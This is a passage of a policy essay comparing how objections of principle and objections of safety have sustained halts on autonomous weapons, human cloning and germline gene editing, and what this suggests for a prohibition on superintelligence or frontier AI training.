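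The reply is a serious problem for the argument from consent, because the sick never agreed to the ban. A vote would give them a say, but healthy people could outvote them. Someone who believes that nobody may impose a grave harm on others without their agreement can't easily dismiss this. The best available defence is that building superintelligence would be irreversible, but people who voted against it could vote again the following year.

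Weizenbaum's objection is fairly easy to accept because it forbids so little. A defendant who can't have an AI judge still gets a human one. Denying a lonely patient an AI therapist would be harsher when the wait for a human one is two years, and in that case it seems better to let the patient choose.

The objection about suffering withstands the reply best, provided that the systems would suffer, or that there is at least a serious chance they would. We don't usually think that doctors wrong their patients by refusing to experiment on unwilling people, however useful the results would be. Similarly, Beckers says that we must not count an AI's suffering for less than a human's. But if the systems turned out to feel nothing, people would have gone without the cures and nobody would have been protected.

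## What does the debate on autonomous weapons show about objections that better technology cannot answer?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have spent more than a decade looking for an objection that would hold even if the machines worked perfectly. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own after someone activates it. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026), that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone isn't autonomous if a pilot chooses each target. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI, since even a landmine goes off without anyone choosing its victim.

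Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that the organisation published *Losing Humanity*, its case against autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, launched the following April to seek a ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute called for a narrower ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, according to Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

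The campaign gave two reasons for a ban. It wrote on its website, quoted in the blog post *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". It also predicted that robots would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians and would therefore break the laws of war. Better robots could prove the prediction wrong, but the moral objection would still apply to them.

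### Telling a rifle from an umbrella

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The philosopher Robert Sparrow explained in 2016 why this is hard for a machine. It has to tell a man with a rifle from a man with a folded umbrella, and a soldier lying in ambush from one too badly wounded to fight, whom the law protects from attack. Judging proportionality is harder still, because the number of civilian deaths an attacker may risk depends on how much the target matters to the war and whether there will be another chance to hit it.

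Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, a person's act counts as direct participation if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A machine would therefore have to understand why people act as they do.

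Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that future machines might behave better in battle than people do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is surer of its target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules.

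He compares robots with real soldiers, who often behave badly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that he relies mainly on a US Army survey from the Iraq War. In that survey, troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and showed that they often didn't know what a war crime was. If robots made fewer mistakes than these soldiers, fewer civilians would die, even if the robots were far from perfect.

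Sparrow thinks Arkin badly underestimates the difficulty, especially in cities, but he concedes that a machine might do well in some settings. There are few civilians underwater, and tanks and warplanes have shapes and radar signatures that distinguish them from cars and airliners. The objection from poor judgement therefore loses force setting by setting, and a campaign that relied on it alone might have to accept robot submarines long before robot infantry.

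### Looking for an objection that lasts

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) complained that most existing objections to autonomous weapons depended on defects that engineers might fix, and that many would condemn driverless cars just as much. They wanted an objection with neither fault. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later held, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that a principled objection has to count against autonomous weapons even where they would win a just war with the fewest possible casualties on all sides.

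Some arguments that sound principled have trouble meeting this standard. In 2007 Sparrow argued that nobody may wage war without being able to hold someone responsible for the deaths. He thought that if a sufficiently independent robot did the killing, it would be unfair to blame its programmer or its commander, and pointless to blame the robot. Skerker and colleagues find it hard to see why having nobody to blame would matter if the robot never made a mistake.

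One objection that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised in 2015 was that no computer can exercise moral judgement, because computers follow explicit rules and moral judgement can't be reduced to explicit rules. If they were right, they added, this would be true of every future machine. But *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* pointed out that year that a machine could learn from large numbers of examples instead of following written principles. Today's language models learn in this way. This removes the simplest reason for thinking that they couldn't have moral judgement, though it doesn't prove that they have it. The objection was supposed to hold whatever the state of technology, but it depended on an assumption about how computers work.

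### A decision that a human has to make

Peter Asaro, another philosopher, avoided this problem in 2012 by arguing about who may decide to kill, however well a machine might do it. His argument is roughly this:

1. Killing someone is legitimate only if it isn't arbitrary, which requires somebody to consider that person's life and make an informed decision.
2. The laws of war give this duty to people, who have to use judgement and compassion as well as apply rules.
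3. A commander can pass the duty on only to someone else who can be responsible for it.
4. A machine can't be responsible, so nobody may leave the decision to a machine.

Asaro compares this to a fair trial. A defendant has a right to question the rules and appeal to another person's understanding, and he thinks a computer judge would take this right away, however accurate its verdicts. Weizenbaum objected to computer judges on similar grounds. Asaro also wants the person who decides to have time, training and information, so it would not be enough for a tired, badly informed soldier to approve a list of targets on a screen.

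Asaro's opponents can say that the laws of war assume human fighters only because there were no others when people wrote them. That seems right about the wording. It doesn't answer his first premise, but that premise is a moral claim that a reader either finds convincing or doesn't. The requirement also has a military disadvantage, because a submarine often can't radio for permission and some attacks happen too fast for anyone to consider. Asaro doesn't settle how a treaty should treat borderline cases such as missile defences.

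*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) brought the issue to the United Nations. Christof Heyns, a lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, wanted states to stop developing autonomous weapons for the time being. He argued that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have "life and death powers over humans" (quoted in JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013). This argument concerns dignity, or what a person is owed when someone decides whether he lives or dies, so it would apply even if robots killed fewer people.

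Yet Heyns asked for a pause. CRIN's *UN expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots* quotes its purpose as allowing "serious and meaningful international engagement". The halt he proposed was therefore temporary, even though one of its grounds was a principle, and a discussion among governments could have ended it without any progress in robotics. Governments held that discussion without the pause, after 117 states agreed in November 2013 to an expert meeting the following May.

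### Killing for the right reasons

The other objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concerns motives. A racist soldier might kill only legitimate targets but do it out of hatred. He would break no rule of war, but most people would still think there was something wrong with sending him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that soldiers ought to act for the right reasons as well as do the right things. A machine without beliefs, desires or consciousness can't act for any reason, so they think there is something wrong with sending it too.

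But a machine that can't act for good reasons also can't act out of hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that such a machine is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only an army of ideal soldiers would clearly be better in this respect.

The objection seems stranger when applied to landmines. Suppose engineers built a mine that could recognise and spare civilians. Purves and his co-authors accept that this mine would face a serious objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because it would select its victims, but not for the right reasons. They also accept that the lives it saved would count in its favour.

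This is because they never claimed that their objection was decisive. They think there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machine were morally much better than human soldiers in other ways. An objection can therefore hold however much the technology improves and still not justify an absolute ban.

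### What a robot says about the enemy

Sparrow's 2016 argument starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat the people we attack as people, and attack them because of something about them, such as being an armed enemy. A soldier who holds her fire because she sees a civilian recognises that person's humanity. If a robot picks the targets, nobody seems to have made this judgement about the people who die.

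Sparrow acknowledges that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away doesn't usually know whom she will kill, and that a soldier who lays a mine can't know. If these attacks are compatible with respect, he concedes, an attack by robot could be too, because the robot might be another tool of the officer who launched it.

Sparrow therefore relies on what people take an act to express. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow points to a survey that found strong public hostility to robots authorised to kill. If most people regard killing by robot as contemptuous, he argues, then it is contemptuous, and governments have good reason to ban it. He admits that this makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might prefer.

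Better targeting wouldn't answer this argument, but a change in public opinion could. In that respect it resembles the EU's case for banning seal products. People may object to robots less as they get used to them, or more if they see what robots do.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), the published reply to Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker and colleagues add that weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause needless suffering, whereas a robot firing an ordinary missile need not cause more suffering than a pilot firing the same missile.

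They offer a different account of why killing by robot might be disrespectful, in which soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to enemies who can understand the value of a human life. A robot can't understand this because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, and an officer can't pass her permission to kill on to it. On this account, Heyns had a point when he mentioned mortality. It also suggests a difference between a robot and a cruise missile, since a human with that permission still chooses the missile's target.

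This argument explains what is special about autonomy better than Sparrow's does, but it covers less, because it is about an agreement between soldiers and gives civilians no complaint of their own. The objection also might not apply to an AI that had its own projects and knew it could die, so even this objection could be overcome by a different kind of machine.

### Fewer dead civilians

*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* illustrates the main counterargument with invented numbers. In its example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the human would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. Anyone who would still send the human has to explain that choice to the people at the 150 additional wrong targets.

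*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that the reasons for a ban have to outweigh strong moral reasons for developing the technology. A ban on AI that might cure sick people faces the same difficulty.

Asaro would give the machine's advice to a human and let the human decide. This works well when there is time, though a human who overrules good advice will bring back some of the mistakes the machine would have avoided. Sparrow thinks it is wrong to compare machines and soldiers by how many civilians they kill. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three, because he owed it to all the civilians not to be careless. That is true of the soldier, but a government choosing which weapon to send also has to consider the additional civilian who would die if it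 sent the one that kills three.

Even if the people at risk prefer one kind of attack to another, their preference doesn't show that the attack is justified. Some have argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow replies that people who must accept one danger or the other haven't freely consented to either. Their preference still seems relevant, since they are the ones who will be bombed.

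*Crimes of Dispassion* questions whether autonomous weapons would be so humane in practice. It argues that they dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because killing becomes a routine that somebody else has authorised, and that this erodes moral restraint. If so, an army with more accurate weapons might attack more often and kill more civilians overall. This worry is serious, but it is a prediction about how armies behave, so evidence could support or weaken it.

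### Two grounds in one treaty

According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest.

The first prohibition is conditional. If engineers made a weapon's effects predictable, the prohibition would no longer cover it, and nobody would have to amend the treaty, though governments would still have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. The second prohibition would still apply to a weapon that targeted people with perfect accuracy. The ICRC defends it partly on principle, saying that humans should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

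But governments could accept the second prohibition for different reasons. One might agree with the ICRC's principle, while another might only doubt that machines can recognise civilians. They could sign the same text today and disagree about it once the machines improved, as governments came to disagree over whaling.

Campaigners ask for something similar. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls for a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The protocol would prohibit some autonomous systems and regulate others. The prospects for an agreement looked fairly good in autumn 2026. A group of government experts had agreed by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, and 163 states backed a UN resolution in October that called for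 negotiations.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

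Decisions under the convention require consensus, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes that any one country can therefore block an agreement. This rule can stop a ban from starting, whereas the whaling commission's rules let a minority keep one in place. The principled arguments may have persuaded many governments, but they haven't convinced the leading military powers to give up weapons they want.

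### What carries over to frontier training

A halt on frontier training that rested on safety alone could lose support in the same way as the objection about umbrellas and rifles. Developers might show that one kind of model was safe, then another, and the halt would cover less each time. A treaty could follow the ICRC's drafting by capping training while nobody can predict how the resulting models will behave, and separately prohibiting whatever governments want to rule out regardless of test results.

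The arguments themselves are much harder to apply to AI training, because they are objections to a particular act done to a person, and a general-purpose model has many other uses. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that didn't also apply to driverless cars. The better an argument separates weapons from other uses of AI, the less reason it gives to oppose training a general-purpose model.

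Asaro also applies his principle outside war, to decisions such as whether to arrest people, evict them or refuse them health care. But there too, the principle supports a rule that humans must make the decisions. It supports a halt on training only if people would break that rule once they had the model.

Heyns and the campaign wanted to stop development as well as use. A machine designed to find and kill people has hardly any other purpose, so a good objection to using it is also a good objection to making it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model trained specifically to choose human targets, but a ban on such models would affect almost no frontier training.

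## What has kept the halt on cloned and gene-edited babies in place?

People who object to cloned or gene-edited babies object to making the child at all, whereas a person can object to some uses of an AI model without objecting to training it. Defenders of the halts on cloning and gene editing argue both that the methods are dangerous and that nobody should make children this way even if the methods were safe. Both halts have lasted for years, so they seem like good cases for finding out which kind of reason has kept them in place.

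### "At this time"

In February 1997 researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult sheep's body cell into an egg. A clone has almost exactly the same genes as the adult. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US government, then considered whether anyone should clone people. *Recommendations of the Commission*, a chapter of its 1997 report, called any attempt to create a child by cloning morally unacceptable "at this time".

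The commissioners agreed on this because the method wasn't safe. Beyond safety there was much less agreement. Some religious thinkers held that cloning a child was wrong in itself, while others thought it could sometimes be justified. The commission thought that harm to a cloned child's sense of individuality, or to society's values, might later justify a ban, but that people needed time to discuss it. It left open whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently.

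It therefore asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years. Before then, an oversight body would report on the science and the ethical questions. Under a draft bill in the files of President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council, the commission would have four and a half years to report, and would advise on whether to continue the ban.

Congress never passed the proposal, though few proposed halts have had such clear terms for ending. *To Clone or Not to Clone*, a CBHD essay by the executive director of the commission's successor, the President's Council on Bioethics, describes how the Senate was still deadlocked in 2002. A significant minority of senators wanted to allow the cloning of embryos for medical research, and another significant minority opposed any bill that permitted it, so the dispute over research also held up the ban on cloned babies.

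### Why safety wasn't enough for the President's Council

In January 2002 the National Academy of Sciences also recommended a ban, for at least five years, on scientific and medical grounds alone. The President's Council on Bioethics, in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), agreed that cloning was dangerous. In experiments on six species of mammal, more than 89% of the cloned embryos that scientists transferred to females did not survive to birth, and many of the animals born alive were abnormal.

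But the Council thought that a case based on safety alone would eventually fail. Many people who are repelled by the idea of cloned children would still be repelled if the method worked perfectly. If researchers kept experimenting until it did, safety might become a "vanishing objection". This had happened with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Critics once argued that even trying to find out whether IVF was safe would be an unethical experiment on a child. Then it worked, and to many people that argument now seems irrelevant.

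The Council also had a stronger argument from safety, that there was no ethical way to learn whether cloning was safe. The first cloned children would be subjects of an experiment they couldn't consent to, and they wouldn't be patients who stood to gain from it. Success in animals couldn't show how large the risk to children was, because the same technique gives very different results in different species.

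If that is right, it is wrong for anyone to do what is needed to meet the safety condition. Frontier training has a similar problem, since a training run creates the system whose safety is in doubt. But the argument stops only people who accept it. Someone who ignored it and produced fifty healthy clones would supply much of the missing evidence, and the Council wanted reasons that would still hold if that happened.

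The Council's main reason concerned what it means to have a child. When parents conceive a child, it gets a mixture of genes that nobody picked, as they did, and the Council thought this helps make it their equal. People who clone a child choose its entire genetic makeup beforehand, and the Council feared that they would come to see the child as a product made to a specification.

The Council also argued that a clone would grow up in the shadow of the original. A boy cloned from his father could see in advance how he would look at fifty, when he might go bald and what diseases he might get. The Council distinguished clones from identical twins, who also share their genes but seem unharmed, because twins start life together and neither has to live up to a life that somebody has already led.

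The argument about identity is a prediction about how clones would feel, and the Council admitted that it had no evidence for it. The argument about procreation is harder to refute, because it doesn't depend on clones' health or happiness. But the Council objected to control over a child's *entire* set of genes, and had no objection to treating genetic disease, even before birth. A couple who had one faulty gene corrected in an embryo would leave the rest to chance, as couples who use IVF do. The best principled argument against cloning therefore seems to have little force against the mildest kind of gene editing.

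### Two conditions for editing

By 2015 CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, had made it realistic to edit a human embryo. Doctors can also use such tools on a patient's blood or eye cells, and the patient's children don't inherit those changes. Editing an embryo, egg or sperm is called heritable or germline editing, because the changes can pass to all of the resulting child's descendants.

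In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington set two conditions for using gene editing to make a baby. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) called it irresponsible to go ahead "unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy, and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy, and scientists and governments were to revisit the question regularly.

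Researchers have to meet the first condition, but the second depends on everyone else. Both are required, so a safe technique that the public rejected would stay forbidden, as would a popular one that was dangerous. The organisers didn't say whose consensus they meant, how broad it had to be or who would measure it. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar pair of demands.

Within two years the second condition had weakened. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2017 that clinical trials for serious diseases could one day begin under strict oversight. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the committee, said in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) that the technique was "not ready now" but might one day be safe enough to attempt.

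The philosopher Françoise Baylis, one of the organisers of the 2015 summit, compares the two documents in The Hastings Center's *Why Avoid the “M-Word” in Human Genome Editing?* The 2015 statement treats germline editing as irresponsible unless certain conditions are met, whereas the 2017 report treats it as permissible if certain conditions are met. The passage she quotes from the report doesn't list consensus among those conditions. She is right that this matters, because a country where people still disagreed would have to wait under the 2015 wording but could go ahead under the 2017 wording if it had a good enough oversight body.

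### The births in China and the call for a moratorium

In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The experiment breached the consensus and was also bad medicine. *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium*, a 2019 article by the American law professor Macintosh, reports that neither girl received the natural mutation that partly protects some people against the virus, and that there are other ways to prevent infection. Since 2003, Chinese guidelines had barred researchers from implanting such embryos, but they set no penalty. He Jiankui was later sentenced to three years in prison.

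A second summit was meeting in Hong Kong that week. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers condemned the experiment and repeated that any clinical use was irresponsible for now. But they also wrote that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Their criteria included a compelling medical need, a lack of reasonable alternatives and "attention to societal effects". They no longer asked for consensus, and said that public acceptance would probably vary from place to place.

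Eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded in *Nature* in March 2019 with a call for a moratorium. They included Baylis and two of CRISPR's inventors, and one of their reasons was that others had weakened the requirement for consensus. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that, under their proposal, governments would pledge to allow no germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would give public notice, discuss the use internationally, assess whether it was justified and make sure that its people broadly supported it.

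The group didn't say that germline editing was wrong. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* quotes their statement that "at this stage, no outcomes should be foreclosed." The group also proposed no legal penalties. Eric Lander, the lead author, told Cohen that countries could enforce the pledge "by international opprobrium".

### Who could end it?

Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call to halt recombinant DNA experiments before Asilomar, also signed the 2019 call. David Baltimore, who co-wrote the 1974 call, opposed the 2019 one. BioEdge reports that Baltimore, the Harvard biologist George Church and George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that nobody could enforce a moratorium and that it was unclear how long it should last and who had the authority to end it.

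The proposal answered the last two by suggesting a five-year halt, after which each government would decide for itself. But it gave no way to tell whether a society had agreed. Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health and supported the moratorium, asked in ASGCT's *NIH’s Collins Calls for Germline Gene Editing Moratorium at Policy Summit* (2019), "Who speaks for society?" The condition is workable if a government can answer that with a vote in parliament, but if every large religious or disability group has to agree, a minority could keep the halt going indefinitely, as the opponents of whaling have done.

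Baltimore also disliked the word "moratorium". He agreed that nobody was ready to edit babies, and conceded in Science News' *A Nobel Prize winner argues banning CRISPR babies won’t work* that this was a moratorium "in a sense". But he thought firm rules would go out of date in such a fast-moving field. Baylis counted four signatories of the 2015 statement who joined the 2019 call and four others, including Baltimore, who supported a temporary prohibition but wouldn't call it a moratorium. The two camps also disagreed about whether the open question was how to proceed or whether to proceed at all.

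Macintosh wants governments to regulate germline editing only for safety and efficacy, whether parents use it to prevent a disease or to enhance a child. The halt would then have a single condition for ending, which researchers could try to meet. She thinks a temporary ban tends to become permanent because people prefer the arrangement they already have. Investors may also avoid research whose approval depends on a consensus that could be impossible to achieve or even to document.

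Her best evidence comes from the United States. Since late 2015, Congress's annual spending bills have included a clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from accepting applications for trials of germline editing. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, so its supporters have to act each year to keep it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it. This fits her theory, but Congress may have kept the clause simply because it still opposes edited babies.

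Her rule would also permit things that most people reject. In a 2018 American poll she cites, 71% favoured editing embryos to prevent an incurable or fatal disease, and 69% opposed editing them to change traits such as intelligence. A regulator who looked only at safety would have no reason to treat the two differently.

### More than a moratorium

Other critics thought the 2019 call was too weak. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, wanted a binding international prohibition. Its *One Week Later* collected reactions from people who agreed. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign, demanded a permanent ban, arguing that the technology meets no medical need. Stuart Newman, of New York Medical College, said experiments had long ago shown that nobody can engineer embryos predictably.

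Both are factual claims that better techniques could prove wrong. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argued in 2015 that the decision belongs to citizens, and no improvement in technique could refute that. Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* quotes their view that the answer "does not lie in the technological details of CRISPR". But citizens might decide to allow germline modification.

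Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, gave a reason why they shouldn't, at least for most uses. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) he argued that free people must be able to see themselves as authoring their own lives. A daughter can argue with her parents about their religion or the career they planned for her, and reject it, but she can't argue with a gene they chose to make her musical. She might feel that her life was partly somebody else's project, and she could never stand in the same relation to her parents as they did to her.

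Michael Sandel, who sat on the President's Council and also opposes designing children, answered arguments of this kind in *The Case against Perfection* (2007). He pointed out that nobody chooses their own genes, so a child whose talents come from chance didn't choose them either. Habermas can reply that being subject to luck is different from being subject to another person's plan. That seems right, but parents already make plans that a child can't undo, such as which language she grows up speaking.

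Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can assume that the child would have agreed. His argument therefore doesn't support the whole halt, which also covers preventing serious disease, the use that most people want.

The halt might also depend on technology more than it seems to. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways of reversing edits undermine the traditional prohibition. If an adult could reverse an edit her parents had chosen, she would have more control over that gene than anyone has over their unedited genes.

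### Ten more years

The five-year moratorium proposed in *Nature* would have expired in March 2024 if governments had adopted it on publication. In May 2025, three organisations that represent makers of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes Bruce Levine, a gene therapy researcher, as saying that nobody has the tools to make germline editing safe, or will have them for at least a decade. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) also cited the small number of uses and the lack of a global ethical consensus.

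These organisations have an interest in the matter because their members treat existing patients, and they fear that another scandal over babies would damage trust in those treatments. They may still be right about the danger. They also proposed more practical enforcement than public condemnation, including stronger laws and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials.

Six months later, after news that companies were trying to normalise germline editing, the three groups restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). This time they made ending the halt conditional on robust governance, a compelling medical reason and proof of safety across several generations, starting with years of studies in monkeys or other primates. Rhesus monkeys take about four years to mature and can live for more than 25,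 so nobody could follow several generations of them through life within the ten years that the groups had asked for. The groups added that ethical concerns would remain even if the results were good.

Smith and Hunt (2026), who both took part in the meeting behind the 2025 call, argued for a moratorium again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They oppose germline editing for "at least the next 10 years" because of a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical and governance concerns. They would keep the moratorium until robust ethical, legal and global governance frameworks exist and society reaches a consensus. Taken literally, their moratorium would end in 2036 at the earliest, a year later than under the 2025 call.

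| Proposal | What researchers must show | What the public or governments must do | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First summit, 2015 | Safety and efficacy resolved | Reach broad societal consensus | No date; regular review |
| Second summit, 2018 | Risks addressed, compelling medical need | Provide oversight and attend to societal effects | No date; start planning for trials |
| *Nature* group, 2019 | The particular use is justified | Consult internationally and secure broad national support | About five years, then case by case |
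| Three societies, 2025 | Safety over several generations, compelling medical need | Create robust governance | Ten years |

### Which reason has held the halt together?

Safety can explain most of the halt so far. Baltimore and Macintosh, who opposed the moratorium, both thought in 2019 that gene editing wasn't ready, so the moratorium's opponents and supporters would both have advised a clinic against using it. It still isn't ready. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. This greatly reduced the chromosome damage that earlier methods had caused, but both teams still found edits in the wrong places and embryos in which only some of the cells had changed.

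That second problem, mosaicism, is especially hard to solve. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that testing a few cells can't show that an edit reached all the others, while testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics whom Hunt quotes, adds the Council's old point about cloning, that any trial requires a pregnancy and a child. She would keep the ban for now on safety grounds alone.

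The condition of consensus has mattered much less, because nobody has had a safe technique and so no government has had to decide whether its people agree. If a simple majority counts as consensus, Americans had already accepted the most serious medical uses by 2018. The condition may still have helped by letting people who object on principle and people who only want better techniques support the same halt without settling their differences.

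Principle probably explains some of the law. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention prohibited heritable changes to the human genome in 1997, long before anyone could make them with much precision. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws are now an obstacle, and Wits University reports that no country's law explicitly permits the practice. But people can support a ban out of fear of accidents as well as respect for the child, and the existence of a law doesn't show which reason its supporters hold more firmly.

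The halt has also required little sacrifice, which I suspect matters as much as any of the arguments. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already use IVF, test the embryos and choose one without it. When both parents carry cystic fibrosis, for instance, three embryos in four should be free of the disease. The halt is a real loss for the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit a disorder, since editing would be their only way to have a healthy child of their own. Frontier AI has over a billion users and the backing of some of the world's richest companies, so a halt on training would face far more pressure than this one has.

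No technique for cloning or gene-editing babies has ever been safe enough, so nobody knows whether objections of principle alone would sustain the halt. The history of IVF suggests they might not. Baltimore expects "tremendous pressure" from couples as soon as a doctor can safely give them the child they want, and thinks most people will side with the couples.

One of Wits University's main takeaways from a national dialogue in South Africa in October 2026 was that making gene editing safe would not settle the questions of unequal access, eugenic misuse and what editing would mean for people who live with genetic conditions. But Donrich Thaldar, a law professor who spoke there, argued that the constitutional right to make one's own reproductive choices should cover editing. If a court agreed, a government that wanted to keep the halt after editing became safe would have to defend it on grounds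 other than safety.

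## Can a rule hold firm and still answer to evidence?

A government could prepare for the day when gene editing becomes safe by writing both kinds of reason into its law from the start. The organisers of the 2015 gene-editing summit combined them in this way when they asked for both safety and public consensus. People have since proposed similar rules for superintelligence and for mirror life, another feared technology. Each rule fixes some terms, lets others change as people learn more, and assigns the burden of proof.

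### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 32,000 people had signed by the time thezvi explained why he was one of them in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

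The prohibition applies by default, and anyone who wants to end it has to persuade both scientists and the public. Research could satisfy the scientists, but the public would still have to agree. As with the 2015 gene-editing conditions, meeting only one condition would leave the prohibition in place.

The phrase "not lifted before" sets minimum conditions for ending the prohibition. It doesn't oblige anyone to end it once both conditions hold, so a person who never wants superintelligence can sign alongside one who would build it as soon as they were met.

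Supporters give different reasons for a prohibition. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for an international prohibition because "there is no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI vastly smarter than people. A technical solution would remove that reason. In *The perpetual technological cage*, another signatory objects that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. That objection would remain even if the technical problem were solved. The British politician Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, describes the demand as a prohibition "for the foreseeable future", which fits either reason.

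*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo, thezvi reports. Like the majorities that Aguirre reports, these figures don't show how people would vote after a proof of safety, because someone who thinks nobody should *ever* build superintelligence also thinks nobody should build it before it is safe. If 50 of those 64 points came from people who would accept a safe system, a proof would produce a majority in favour. If only 20 did, 44% of Americans would still refuse, and few would call that strong buy-in. To distinguish these cases, pollsters would have to offer "never" and "not until proven safe" as separate answers.

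### What the critics dislike

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, called the Statement counterproductive. He thinks only a global body with nearly unchecked power could enforce it, and such a body would be worse than the race it stopped. Thezvi replied that these aren't the only two options. Another supporter pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

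Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever do this. The idea of "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had imagined that the drafters included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

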